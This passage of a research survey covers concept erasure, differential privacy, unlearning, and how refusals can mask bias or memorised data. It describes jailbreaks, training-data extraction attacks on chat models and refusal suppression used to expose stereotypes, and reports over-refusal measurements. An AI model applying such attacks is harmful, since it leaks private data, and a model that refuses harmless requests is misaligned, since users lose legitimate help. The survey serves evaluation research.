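$$v' = (2,\ 1) - 2 \times (0.6,\ 0.8) = (0.8,\ -0.6)$$

The new vector has no gender component, since $0.8 \times 0.6 - 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0$. The word "surgeon", at $(0.2,\ -1.4)$, leans the other way, with a dot product of $-1$. Projection moves it to $(0.8,\ -0.6)$ as well, because in this small example the two words differed only in gender. Real word vectors have hundreds of dimensions, and the method deletes one or a few.

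Projection would remove the male meaning from a word such as "father", so Bolukbasi and colleagues set out to keep gender associations that are part of a word's definition. The survey *Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2024) similarly distinguishes factual gender information, such as the pronoun "she", from bias, such as the link between "nurse" and women. Deleting both could make a model less able to identify whom a pronoun refers to.

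Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out when this kind of removal is complete. A linear classifier makes predictions from a weighted sum of a vector's coordinates. It can do no better than guess a person's group $Z$ from a vector $X$ exactly when every group has the same average vector:

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z = i] = \mathbb{E}[X] \quad \text{for every group } i$$

LEACE makes the smallest change that achieves this. The team tested it on short biographies, using a classifier that predicted each person's profession from vectors produced by BERT, an older language model. The equal-opportunity gap between women and men, averaged over professions, fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. When the team retrained the classifier on the altered vectors, the gap rose to 0.158, which undid about two-thirds of the improvement.

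This result is consistent with the proof, which guarantees that a linear classifier's average score is the same for each group. That guarantee corresponds to the overall gap in outcomes. It does not extend to equal opportunity, because the groups' average scores can still differ among people who really belong to a profession.

Linear removal is designed to block only linear classifiers. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022), non-linear classifiers still recovered gender from word vectors more than 90% of the time after linear removal. Language models are also non-linear, so they might recover removed concepts too. According to *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), strong removal often requires deleting a large part of the representation, which can make the rest less useful.

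Researchers later found that refusal also has a roughly linear form inside many chat models, as Coalson and Hong explain. Gender and refusal are mathematically similar in this way, but removing a gender direction does not make a model more likely to refuse a dangerous request.

### Differential privacy

Concept removal targets a pattern that runs through many texts. Differential privacy limits what a model can learn from any single one. A randomised training method $\mathcal{A}$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $Q$ of possible trained models,

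$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D) \in Q] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[\mathcal{A}(D') \in Q] + \delta$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means that adding or removing one record hardly changes the probability that training produces any particular model, and $\delta$ allows for rare exceptions. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain record was in the training data. If $\varepsilon = 2$, then $e^{\varepsilon} \approx 7.4$ and, ignoring $\delta$, nothing they learn from the model can justify raising that estimate above $7.4/8.4$, or about 88%. If $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the limit is about 52%.

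Models learn through many small updates, so private training has to limit a record's effect on each update. The method of Abadi and colleagues, from 2016, handles a batch of $B$ examples in three steps:

1. Compute a gradient $g_i$ for each example, which gives the change to the model that would fit that example better.
2. Clip the gradient by shrinking it to length $C$ if it is longer than that.
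3. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise and divide by $B$.

In symbols,

$$\bar{g}_i = \frac{g_i}{\max(1,\ \|g_i\|/C)}, \qquad \tilde{g} = \frac{1}{B}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{B} \bar{g}_i + \mathcal{N}(0,\ \sigma^2 C^2 I)\Big)$$

With $C = 1$, an unusual record whose gradient has length 10 can move the model no further than a record whose gradient has length 1. The noise, whose size depends on $\sigma$, then hides most of the remaining influence. Large batches help because they spread the same noise over more examples, which reduces its effect.

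Sinha and colleagues used this approach for the entire pretraining of VaultGemma, a Google model with a billion parameters. They set $\varepsilon$ to 2 and $\delta$ to about one in ten billion, and used batches of about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens each. In the standard memorisation test, they prompted the model with 50-token openings from roughly a million training passages and detected no memorised text, even when they allowed small differences from the original. They did detect memorised text in the output of Gemma 2, which Google trained on the same mixture of data without differential privacy.

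The privacy protection made VaultGemma much less capable. It answered 11% of the questions on a trivia test correctly, compared with 40% for an ordinary Gemma model of the same size. Sinha and colleagues judged it about as useful overall as non-private models from five years earlier.

The guarantee is also narrower than the word "private" may suggest. VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence at a time and treats repeated sequences as separate records, but a document could enter the training mixture up to seven times. For $k$ copies, the standard bound on $\varepsilon$ grows to $k\varepsilon$. Seven copies raise it from 2 to 14, and $e^{14}$ is about 1.2 million, so the formal guarantee then offers almost no protection. The same problem arises if a secret appears in many different documents.

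Using private training only for fine-tuning protects the fine-tuning data but not what the model memorised earlier. Private training also does not protect documents that a company puts into the model's context during a conversation.

Differential privacy's guarantee does not cover toxicity and stereotypes, because they recur in thousands of texts. Clipping and noise limit each text's contribution but still let the model learn what the texts have in common, which is what makes private training useful.

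### Unlearning, from deletion requests to dangerous knowledge

Differential privacy has to be in place before training starts, whereas machine unlearning began with the question of how to remove someone's data from a finished model at their request. Cao and Yang introduced the term in 2015 for systems that could remove chosen data and its effects. Interest grew with the European Union's data protection regulation, which gives people a right, with exceptions, to have companies delete their personal data. Bogen and colleagues note that it is still legally unsettled whether this right extends to trained models. Machine learning researchers often assume that it does.

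The obvious solution is to delete the record and train a new model without it. For a large model this is usually too expensive to do for every request, so researchers look for a cheaper procedure $\mathcal{U}$ with nearly the same result. If $F$ is the data to forget, the aim is

$$\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(D), F) \;\approx_{\varepsilon,\delta}\; \mathcal{A}(D \setminus F)$$

The symbol $\approx_{\varepsilon,\delta}$ means that the inequality from differential privacy holds in both directions. *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) states the goal as making the two models' behaviour indistinguishable on any text, by any metric.

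Later, researchers began to use unlearning against hazardous capabilities, such as knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) describes this change and lists methods that retrain a model on chosen examples or edit its internal workings. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) gives a typical objective. Write $W$ for the model's parameters and $\Delta W$ for the change to them:

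$$\max_{\Delta W}\ L_{\text{forget}}(W + \Delta W) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{keep}}(W + \Delta W) - L_{\text{keep}}(W) \le \eta$$

In words, the goal is to make the model as bad as possible at the hazardous subject while its error on everything else rises by no more than a small amount $\eta$. The formula contains no retrained model. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, therefore want to reserve "unlearning" for deleting specified data. They would call the other goals suppression, editing or alignment, depending on the method.

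*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) proposes calling the removal of particular examples "untraining" and keeping "unlearning" for the removal of everything those examples represent. Suppose 400 training documents explain a dangerous technique and a developer has found 20 of them. Untraining should produce a model that has learned from the other 380 but not those 20, so it may still be able to explain the technique. Unlearning should produce a model that has learned from none of the 400.

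A measure of memorisation that they describe shows why the two goals need different proof. For a record with input $x$ and correct answer $y$, it is

$$\text{mem} = \Pr[f(x) = y \mid \text{trained with the record}] - \Pr[f(x) = y \mid \text{trained without it}]$$

In one invented case, a model gives a woman's phone number correctly 60% of the time if her record was in the training data, and almost never otherwise. In another, it answers a virology question correctly 90% of the time with a certain paper in the data and 89% without it. Deleting the woman's record should lower the first figure from 60% to nearly zero, while deleting the paper should lower the second by one percentage point. A method that lowered the second figure to 25% would have failed to reproduce a model retrained without the paper.

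To prove that a record no longer influences a model, a tester needs to compare that model with one trained without the record. One common test, membership inference, tries to tell whether a record was in the training data. A low score on questions about the record is not enough, because a model that refuses all such questions also gets a low score but may behave quite differently from the model trained without the record.

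To prove that a capability is gone, testers have to check the ways someone might bring it back. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* says that, ideally, the model should still be unable to show the behaviour when people try to extract it, in unfamiliar settings such as foreign languages, and after small amounts of further training. This is a worst-case standard, like the one in jailbreaking research. Testers cannot try everything, so they can show only that the attempts they made failed.

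Current methods often fall short of it. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, which trains a model to disrupt its internal processing of hazardous text while leaving other text alone. The method worked well at first and, unlike filtering the training data, also stopped models from using hazardous information in the prompt. But further training on unrelated text quickly undid it. Combining circuit breaking with filtering gave better protection than either alone, although no combination held up in every test.

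A model can also meet one standard and fail the other. Triantafillou and colleagues observe that a differentially private model already meets the untraining standard for any single record, within its privacy limits. The same model can still give expert-level information about dangerous viruses, because it learned the subject from many documents.

Benchmark evaluations often mix the two standards. Yoon and colleagues explain that the TOFU benchmark compares the altered model with a retrained one, but that some later studies omitted that comparison. Another benchmark, WMDP, measures whether a model does worse on questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. That is a reasonable first check for hazardous knowledge, but it doesn't show whether a company has honoured a deletion request. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) still lists guarantees of forgetting among the field's unsolved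 problems.

Even if a company honours a deletion request perfectly, its model's output can still violate the person's privacy. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a model that has never been given a person's medical record but infers their health from an address in the prompt and from data about similar people.

Researchers have also proposed unlearning for toxic language and bias. Triantafillou and colleagues restrict their definition of unlearning to behaviours that come from a well-defined part of the training data. Openly abusive text may qualify, but the surgeons' biographies do not, because the imbalance is in their proportions. Deleting them all would also remove what the model knows about surgeons.

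### Are the problems distinct?

Success on one of the four problems does not imply success on another. For example, refusal changes a model's responses, so it can reduce toxic output and misuse, but it does not equalise how the model treats different groups or erase memorised data.

One possible counterexample is a definition of fairness that has nearly the same mathematical form as differential privacy. Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, proposed it with several colleagues in 2012. It requires that people who are similar for the purposes of a task have similar chances of each outcome. But differential privacy limits how much a trained model may change when one person's record is added or removed, while this definition of fairness limits how differently a finished system may treat two people. A model can therefore be differentially private and still reject every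 applicant from one group.

Some methods do combine aims. Goel, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *PSA*, combined differential privacy with steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its internal activations as it writes. To find the vector for one layer of the model, they took $n$ prompts, each with a desired and an undesired answer, and computed the difference $d_i$ between the activations for the two answers. Ordinary steering uses the average of these differences. If the examples come from patients' records, though, the average may reveal something about one patient. The private version therefore clips and rescales each difference to get $\bar{d}_i$, and adds noise:

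$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bar{d}_i + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

With 1,000 examples, each of the five steered layers had an $\varepsilon$ of 0.4, for a total of 2.0. With 290 examples, the total was 6.6, because one person has more influence on an average over fewer examples. On most tests, the private vectors worked about as well as ordinary ones.

Goel and colleagues also tried to detect which of two planted examples had gone into the vector. For one model, noise raised the false alarm rate from 4% to 10% and the miss rate from 1.8% to 19%. The noise therefore made the private version harder to attack, but the attack still usually worked.

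This method serves two aims in one procedure, but each aim needs a separate part. Without the noise, steering would still change the model's behaviour but would lose its privacy guarantee. That guarantee covers only the steering examples, not text the model memorised in pretraining. The seven behaviours in the study included refusal but not toxicity or group bias.

Data filtering is a better reason to treat the problems together, as Weidinger and colleagues recognised in 2021. But a filter still needs a separate rule for each target, and none of those rules detects an imbalance between groups.

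In the table, "addresses" means a technique acts directly on what an area measures, even if it does not solve the problem. The fairness column covers differences in how a model treats groups, not openly stated stereotypes.

| Technique | Toxicity | Fairness | Privacy | Jailbreaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Partly | Does not address | Partly | Partly |
| Preference and refusal training | Addresses | Does not address | Partly | Addresses |
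| Guard models | Addresses | Does not address | Partly | Addresses |
| Removing a concept such as gender | Does not address | Partly | Does not address | Does not address |
| Differential privacy | Does not address | Does not address | Addresses | Does not address |
| Unlearning particular records | Does not address | Does not address | Addresses | Does not address |
| Unlearning a capability | Partly | Does not address | Does not address | Partly |

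## Can refusals hide bias and memorised data?

When a model declines to answer, a tester has little to score. Many fairness and privacy tests count the refusal as a pass. Deniz and colleagues, for example, credited models for declining to disclose bank details. The refusal may protect someone in that conversation, but the model can still retain the data or a bias and reveal it when a user asks differently.

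### How a refusal becomes a pass

BBQ, a widely used fairness test, gives a model a short story about two people from different groups and asks, for example, which of them was bad at maths. In its ambiguous questions, the story doesn't say, so the correct answer is "cannot tell" or similar. *Silenced Biases* (Himelstein, LeVi et al., 2025) cites an earlier finding that GPT-4 declined to choose on 98% of BBQ questions. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) similarly expects a fair model either to refuse such questions completely or to give an unbiased answer.

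Suppose a model refuses a share $r$ of questions, and a share $c$ of the answers it does give are biased. If the tester counts refusals as unbiased, the measured rate of bias is

$$b = (1 - r)\,c$$

As $r$ approaches 1, $b$ approaches zero whatever the value of $c$.

This rule can even reverse a comparison between groups. In a hypothetical case, a model gets 100 questions about each of two groups. It answers 90 about group A, and 9 of those answers are biased. It answers 40 about group B, and 8 are biased. So 10% of its answers about group A are biased, compared with 20% for group B. Counting refusals as passes lowers these rates to 9% and 8%, so the model appears to treat group B slightly better, although it refused 60% of the questions about that group.

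Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) observed a milder version of this effect in *Refusal Is Not Scored*. They gave three small open models prompts about Americans and North Koreans, and only Llama 3.1 refused any. In one set of prompts, it refused 43 of 60 about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. With refusals excluded, its answers about North Koreans were 2.16 times as biased as those about Americans, according to a test based on a list of biased words. Including refusals lowered the ratio to 1.95. One of the seven automated tests showed a larger gap with refusals included, but only because its list of hurtful words contained "can", which matched the start of "can't". The study is better evidence about the tests than about the model, because the model may have been reacting to sanctions on North Korea rather than to nationality.

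Larger models can also refuse prompts about one group more often than another. In *Harm Laundering in GPT Models*, Wyer, Black and Al Moubayed (2026) asked GPT-5 to complete sentence openings such as "Women can". Without a system prompt, it refused 11.5% of the openings about women and 0.6% of those about men. The team excluded refusals from scoring and noted that this probably made the text about women look less harmful.

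Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, measured what such refusals cost. They gave OpenAI and Anthropic models a guessing game in which another participant reports the colour of a chip drawn from an urn. The model has to estimate how likely the participant is to tell the truth. An estimate of exactly 0.5 makes the report worthless, so the researchers counted it as declining to judge. In one configuration, a small OpenAI model declined to judge 46% of participants described as Black and 9% of those described as white. When it did judge, it trusted the Black participants slightly more, at 0.85 compared with 0.81. Over all sessions, the average trust was

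$$0.54 \times 0.85 + 0.46 \times 0.5 \approx 0.69 \quad \text{(Black)}, \qquad 0.91 \times 0.81 + 0.09 \times 0.5 \approx 0.78 \quad \text{(white)}$$

An audit that dropped the declined cases would have found a small advantage for Black participants. But the pattern differed between models. Claude Opus 5 never declined, and a larger OpenAI model declined white participants more often.

### Making a model choose

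Counting refusals shows whether they are unequal, but it is harder to find out what a model would have said if it had not refused. Himelstein and colleagues tried to do this with ten open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, each with 2 to 14 billion parameters.

The researchers wrote 4,800 questions by combining 30 roles, 16 categories such as race and religion, and ten wordings. Each question lists ten groups in random order and asks which is most likely to fit a role. A third of the roles are flattering ("a promotable employee"), a third damning ("terrorist") and a third neutral ("a person who drinks water"). The researchers tested each model on the questions twice, first normally and then with its tendency to refuse suppressed.

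They defined a fair model as one that picks each group equally often, which here means 10% of the time. If $P(g)$ is the share of answers that pick group $g$ for a given role, one measure of unfairness is the difference between the largest and smallest $P(g)$. This measure is much like the group fairness gap.

A second measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, takes all ten groups into account:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_{g} P(g)\,\log\frac{P(g)}{1/10}$$

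Both measures are zero for a model that picks each group equally often. If a model picks one group 91% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, the gap is 0.90 and the divergence is about 1.80, close to its maximum of 2.30.

The table gives the share of questions for which seven of the models named exactly one group in at least one of several attempts.

| Model | Normal behaviour | Refusal suppressed |
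|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B | 12.9% | 94.3% |
| Llama-2-13B | 17.8% | 99.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 19.6% | 100% |
| Gemma-7B | 48.7% | 98.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 64.4% | 97.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 85.9% | 99.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.3% | 99.98% |

Many of the choices followed stereotypes. Llama-3.1-8B chose "Muslim" as the likeliest terrorist about 90% of the time, "Black" as the likeliest reoffender 56% of the time, and "American" as the strongest job candidate 91% of the time. All ten models' choices differed significantly from an even split, and neither newer nor larger models were consistently fairer.

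Himelstein and colleagues ran BBQ on Llama-3.1-8B to check whether suppressing refusals had itself distorted the answers. With the "cannot tell" option available, suppression changed little: the share of ambiguous questions that the model declined to answer fell from 73% to 69%, and its bias scores stayed about the same. When the option was removed, the normal model still refused 69% of the time, while the model with refusal suppressed refused only 37% of the time and gave more extreme biased answers. The hidden preferences therefore appeared mainly when refusal was suppressed and the model had no legitimate way to abstain.

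The researchers also tried an ordinary jailbreak. Two runs were about equally successful but produced different patterns of bias, which suggests that the attack itself shaped the answers. Their own method was more stable. Across ten versions, the answers from any two overlapped by at least 75% on average. The results are therefore unlikely to be an accident of one version, though all ten could share the same distortion.

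### When refusing is the right answer

The main objection to this experiment is that the questions give no grounds for choosing an answer. A model can't infer a terrorist's religion from a list of ten religions, so refusing is correct. A person forced to pick might name a stereotype they know but don't believe. A model may likewise produce the most familiar association without relying on it in any real task.

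Some of the results support this objection. Qwen2.5-14B chose Vladimir Putin 97% of the time when asked which politician on a list was most likely to be a "genocidal dictator". The measure counts this as extreme unfairness, although the model may have been drawing on facts about particular people. Qwen2.5-7B chose "white" 83% of the time for a person who sleeps at night, which looks more like a default guess than a prejudice. Llama-3.1-8B, the source of several of the most striking examples, already answered 92% of the questions normally, so its refusals were hiding very little.

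Forced choices may also predict behaviour badly. In the hiring experiment by Gao and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B slightly favoured applicants with Black-sounding names. Someone predicting its hiring decisions from its answers about reoffenders would probably have got the direction of this bias wrong.

The objection is much weaker when the job requires a choice. A recruiter who asks for the best five of 200 applicants expects five names, and Castleman and colleagues found that models don't reliably decline to rank equally qualified people. A preference that refusals conceal elsewhere could then affect who gets an interview. But the best way to test for such a preference is to have the model rank matched applicants, which doesn't require suppressing refusals. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) takes a similar approach with models that accept images.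 It gives the model a picture as information about the user, then sets an unrelated task, such as writing a story. None of the models refused, whereas earlier tests had high refusal rates.

Himelstein and colleagues therefore give good evidence that a model can still contain a stereotype when it refuses to answer, but much weaker evidence of how often that stereotype would harm anyone.

### Dialect, conversation and hostile prompts

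Researchers can also find bias without special access to a model, if the input doesn't trigger a refusal. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 versions of five language models on short texts in African American English or Standardized American English. In one setting, the two texts had the same meaning, with one beginning "I be so happy" and the other "I am so happy", for example. The models had to judge what the speaker was like, and the prompt never mentioned race.

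The strongest associations of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were all positive when the researchers asked directly about African Americans, but all negative when they used dialect instead. The models' stereotypes about dialect speakers were more negative than any that psychologists had recorded among Americans since 1933. The models also matched these speakers with less prestigious jobs and, in hypothetical murder trials, sentenced them to death more often. Training with human feedback had widened the gap between the two kinds of stereotype by improving only the answers to direct questions, so a test that names the group would have missed the problem.

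Those models are old, but *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) found dialect bias in three later ones. The study used 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same intent, and each model rated the tweets on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The bias was larger when a model saw both tweets together. For DeepSeek-V3, the number of traits with at least a medium-sized gap rose from 8 to 11, and the average gap, relative to its spread, grew by 52%. This matters for hiring because ranking applicants means comparing them.

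The two studies had different results on open bias. Kondapally and colleagues found that, in side-by-side comparisons, naming the dialect widened the gap for two of the three models, so training had not removed bias when prompts were explicit. The results may differ because Hofmann and colleagues named a racial group, while Kondapally and colleagues named a dialect. Training may have made models careful about named racial groups but not about named dialects.

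Conversations can also bring out bias that direct questions miss. In *CoBia*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and Diesner (2025) built conversations in which the model appeared to have already made a biased claim about a group, then checked whether it would reject a biased follow-up question. They tested 11 models with claims about 112 groups. Llama-3.3-70B gave biased answers to 20% of direct questions, but to 86% of items when they counted a failure in either of two versions of the conversation. For Gemma-2-27B, the rate rose from 2% to 27%.

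Part of this increase comes from giving the model two chances to fail, though Llama-3.3-70B still failed 77% of the time in one version alone. Llama-3.3-70B was also the main judge, so it graded its own answers. A separate judge from IBM gave it lower failure rates, 13% for direct questions and 49% for the conversations, but that judge agreed with human raters only slightly more than chance. The increase appears with both judges, so it is more credible than either judge's exact figures. It is still hard to interpret, because a model that goes along with a planted claim may be prejudiced or may just be staying consistent with the conversation.

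*FLEX* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models keep giving a neutral answer under pressure. It added hostile instructions, assigned personas or small changes in wording to 3,145 questions from BBQ and two other bias tests. The correct answer was always "Not enough information". Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 67% on the original questions to 37% on the altered ones. Mistral-7B's fell from 59% to 41%, so it did better than Llama under pressure despite starting lower. A GPT-4 model's accuracy fell only from 85% to 78%.

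The drops are large partly because Jung and colleagues kept only questions that GPT-3.5 had answered fairly, and paired each with an alteration that usually made GPT-3.5 fail. Some errors may also reflect confusion rather than bias, since a model that misunderstands a reworded question can pick the wrong person without preferring either group. The results show that a good score on a standard fairness test doesn't guarantee the same behaviour with a hostile user, but they are little evidence of how models behave with the average user.

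### Memorised data in a chat model

Memorised text can stay hidden even when a chat model doesn't refuse. After preference training, the model usually answers in its own words instead of continuing a passage, so it repeats less of its training data even if it has memorised some of it.

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, by Milad Nasr and others, showed in 2023 that a chat model can seem private even when its memorised training data can be extracted. Under existing extraction methods, the ChatGPT model GPT-3.5-turbo seemed about 50 times more private than any earlier model. The team then found an attack that made the model stop behaving like an assistant and produce training data 150 times as often. They recovered more than 10,000 examples for about $200 and estimated that more queries could yield over ten times as many.

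OpenAI kept the training data secret, so the researchers compared the outputs with nine terabytes of public web text. In their earlier tests on open models, they counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens. They chose that length after looking for accidental overlaps between the training data and news articles written later. Apart from quotations, they found none longer than 25 tokens, so a match of 50 tokens is very unlikely to be accidental.

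Nasr and colleagues' attack worked on only one of the commercial models they tried, and they gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing. The result therefore doesn't show how much current models leak. The more lasting finding is that a model can look private in normal use while retaining a great deal of its training data.

Later work supports this. In January 2026, Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues reported extracting long passages of published books from several commercial chat models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 produced them without a jailbreak. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so only after a jailbreak, and then sometimes reproduced whole books almost word for word. Popular books appear in training data many times, so these results don't show that the same models would reveal a private address that appeared once. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) extends this research to text from later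 stages of training.

Privacy defences added after training can look equally sound under direct questions.

### What an attack can prove

Adversarial testing gives privacy researchers stronger evidence than it gives fairness researchers. If an attack recovers a long, distinctive passage of training data that was not in the prompt, the model must have memorised it. A single successful attack is therefore enough to show that a refusal was hiding memorised data.

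Unlike memorised text, a biased answer can't be checked against an original. The bias may already have been in the model, or the hostile prompt may have introduced it, as the two jailbreak runs by Himelstein and colleagues suggest. An attack can still show that a model's fair behaviour is fragile, which matters if hostile users can reach the model or if ordinary conversations drift towards similar answers. But Nikeghbal and colleagues warn that their failure rates come from a stress test and don't indicate how often the failures occur in actual use.

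Failed attacks are weak evidence that a model is free of bias or memorised data, because the testers may not have found the right prompt. For memorised data, a comparison model trained without the record being tested would help, but outsiders rarely have one.

Fairness testers can make their attacks more informative by swapping the groups. Suppose a hostile prompt gets a model to agree that Nigerians are dishonest. The tester should run the same prompt about Norwegians, many times for each group. If the model agrees equally often, the test has shown that the model is easy to manipulate, but not that it is biased against Nigerians.

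## Do models that do well in one area do well in the others?

The largest comparison of models' scores on toxicity, fairness, privacy and jailbreaking tests, by Deniz and colleagues, found little sign of a single weakness behind all four problems. If there were one, a model that did well in one area would usually do well in the others. Some of the results, though, depend on which tests went into each score and on how closely related the models were.

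### What a correlation across models can show

The usual measure is the correlation coefficient $r$. If model $i$ scores $x_i$ in one area and $y_i$ in another, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages over all models, then

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \,\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

A correlation $r$ of 1 means the two scores rise together along a straight line, −1 means one falls along a straight line as the other rises, and 0 means they have no straight-line relationship. Squaring $r$ gives the share of the variation in one score that the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.4 leaves 84% unexplained.

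A high correlation doesn't show that two problems have the same cause. A company with a large safety team may invest in both privacy protection and jailbreak defences, so its models will score well on both even if the methods have nothing in common. A low correlation can also mislead, because if almost every model scores between 95 and 99 on a test, the remaining differences are mostly noise and won't correlate with other scores. Correlations also compare finished models, so a developer can't learn from them how more refusal training would affect a model's privacy. Measuring that effect requires testing the same model before and after the extra training.

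The number of models also matters. *DecodingTrust* (2023), one of the first benchmarks to cover these areas together, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on toxicity, stereotypes, fairness, privacy and robustness. GPT-4 was usually more trustworthy but easier to jailbreak, according to a summary in *TriEval* (Srikantha, Singh and colleagues, 2026). This was an early hint that results can differ between areas, but a correlation across two models is meaningless because two points always lie on a straight line. *TrustLLM* (2024) covered 16 models, and with that many, $r$ must be at least about 0.5 to be clearly distinguishable from chance.

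### Nine scores for 121 models

Deniz and colleagues reused tests from both of these benchmarks in their platform, aiXamine. They gave 121 models 46 tests and averaged the results into nine scores from 0 to 100. Five cover jailbreak resistance, privacy, fairness, over-refusal and "safety alignment", which mostly means declining harmful requests. The other four cover factual accuracy, secure programming, accuracy on text with misleading changes, and accuracy on text in an unusual style. Higher is always better, so a high over-refusal score means few mistaken refusals.

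| Scores compared | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak resistance and over-refusal | −0.39 | −0.54 to −0.20 |
| Safety alignment and over-refusal | −0.22 | −0.40 to −0.02 |
| Privacy and safety alignment | 0.38 | 0.20 to 0.54 |
| Privacy and each of the other eight scores (average size, ignoring sign) | 0.13 | 0.06 to 0.21 |

Models that resisted jailbreaks better tended to refuse more harmless requests. Privacy scores had little correlation with most other scores, and six of the eight correlations were not statistically significant.

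This study does not score toxicity separately. It measures toxicity mainly in two of the nine safety alignment tests, so the published correlations do not show how toxicity relates to the other areas. The results of individual tests allow some comparisons. The toxicity column in the table below comes from a test that uses Jigsaw's Perspective classifier on prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*.

| Model | Toxicity test | Fairness | Privacy | Jailbreak resistance | Over-refusal |
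|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.6 | 67.5 | 91.1 | 51.4 | 94.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.9 | 62.7 | 78.7 | 98.5 | 82.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.7 | 76.7 | 65.1 | 70.3 | 94.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 92.5 | 79.0 | 69.6 | 73.6 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 31.4 | 71.2 | 48.4 | 99.5 | 79.6 |

Qwen3.5-27B had the best jailbreak score of all the models but very poor scores for toxicity and privacy, while GPT-4o had nearly the opposite results. A buyer who looked only at jailbreak tests would therefore choose a model that did poorly in two of the other areas.

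Even within one area, success on one test may not carry over to another. GPT-4o scored 84 against one set of jailbreaks and 5 against an attack that adapts to the model's answers. On average, a model's best and worst results within a jailbreak test were 47 points apart. When the results that make up a score vary this much, a weak correlation with another area is less convincing evidence that the two areas are unrelated.

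### Does safety training leave privacy out?

Deniz and colleagues conclude that privacy is largely independent of the other properties and that standard safety alignment does not address it. The first conclusion holds for most of the scores. If privacy's correlations with all eight scores average 0.13 and its correlation with safety alignment is 0.38, its correlations with the other seven average about 0.09. With 121 unrelated models, chance alone would produce an average of about 0.07.

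The second half of the claim is harder to defend, because privacy's one moderate correlation is with safety alignment. That correlation (0.38) is about as strong as the one between jailbreak resistance and over-refusal (−0.39), which the study treats as evidence of a real trade-off. Privacy and safety alignment may be correlated because refusals raise both scores.

The privacy score also combines four tests that measure different things. One checks whether a model declines to disclose details such as bank accounts. Another compares its judgments about sharing information with those of people, which is close to testing contextual integrity. The remaining two check whether it reproduces email addresses from the Enron collection and personal details from European court cases. The published results for two companies show how these can move in different directions:

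| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-5 mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declining to disclose private details | 98.8 | 97.5 | 91.6 | 99.3 |
| Agreement with people about privacy | 82.7 | 81.4 | 78.7 | 85.7 |
| Enron email addresses | 96.3 | 10.0 | 63.0 | 46.8 |
| Details from court cases | 86.7 | 88.5 | 89.8 | 83.0 |
| Privacy score (average) | 91.1 | 69.4 | 80.8 | 78.7 |

Between the two Claude models, the first two results improved by 7 to 8 points, while the two leak tests got worse by 16 and 7 points. These changes partly offset each other, so the average moved by only 2 points. If newer models generally know more about privacy but also reveal more data, the combined score could fail to correlate with capability even though each part does.

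The largest fall in the study, 21.7 points from GPT-4o to the model it labels GPT-5, comes almost entirely from the Enron test. That test makes up a quarter of the score, so a drop of 86 points on it lowers the average by 21.6. The model labelled GPT-5 was GPT-5 mini, a smaller version, so the study isn't comparing two flagship models. It's also unclear how much of the drop reflects memorisation. Many Enron addresses consist of a first and last name, and half of the test gives the model five examples first, so a capable model may work out an address it never memorised. The study reports no comparison with addresses from outside the training data to rule this out.

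This affects the claim that privacy often gets worse from one generation to the next. The privacy score fell in six of the seven model families compared. Deniz and colleagues count five of these as declines, leaving out one drop of only 0.2 points. If rises and falls were equally likely, scores would fall in at least five of seven families about 23% of the time. The comparisons also mix models of different sizes, such as a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and a much larger successor. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) also found that safety did not improve steadily across versions of the same family, and linked the changes to safety training and specialised fine-tuning as well as to capability.

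### Related models are not independent

Many of the 121 models share training data, methods or a parent model, so they aren't the separate pieces of evidence that standard confidence intervals assume. For example, five of the 20 models with the highest average scores are different sizes of Qwen3.5. All five scored between 98 and 100 for jailbreak resistance and between 48 and 55 for privacy.

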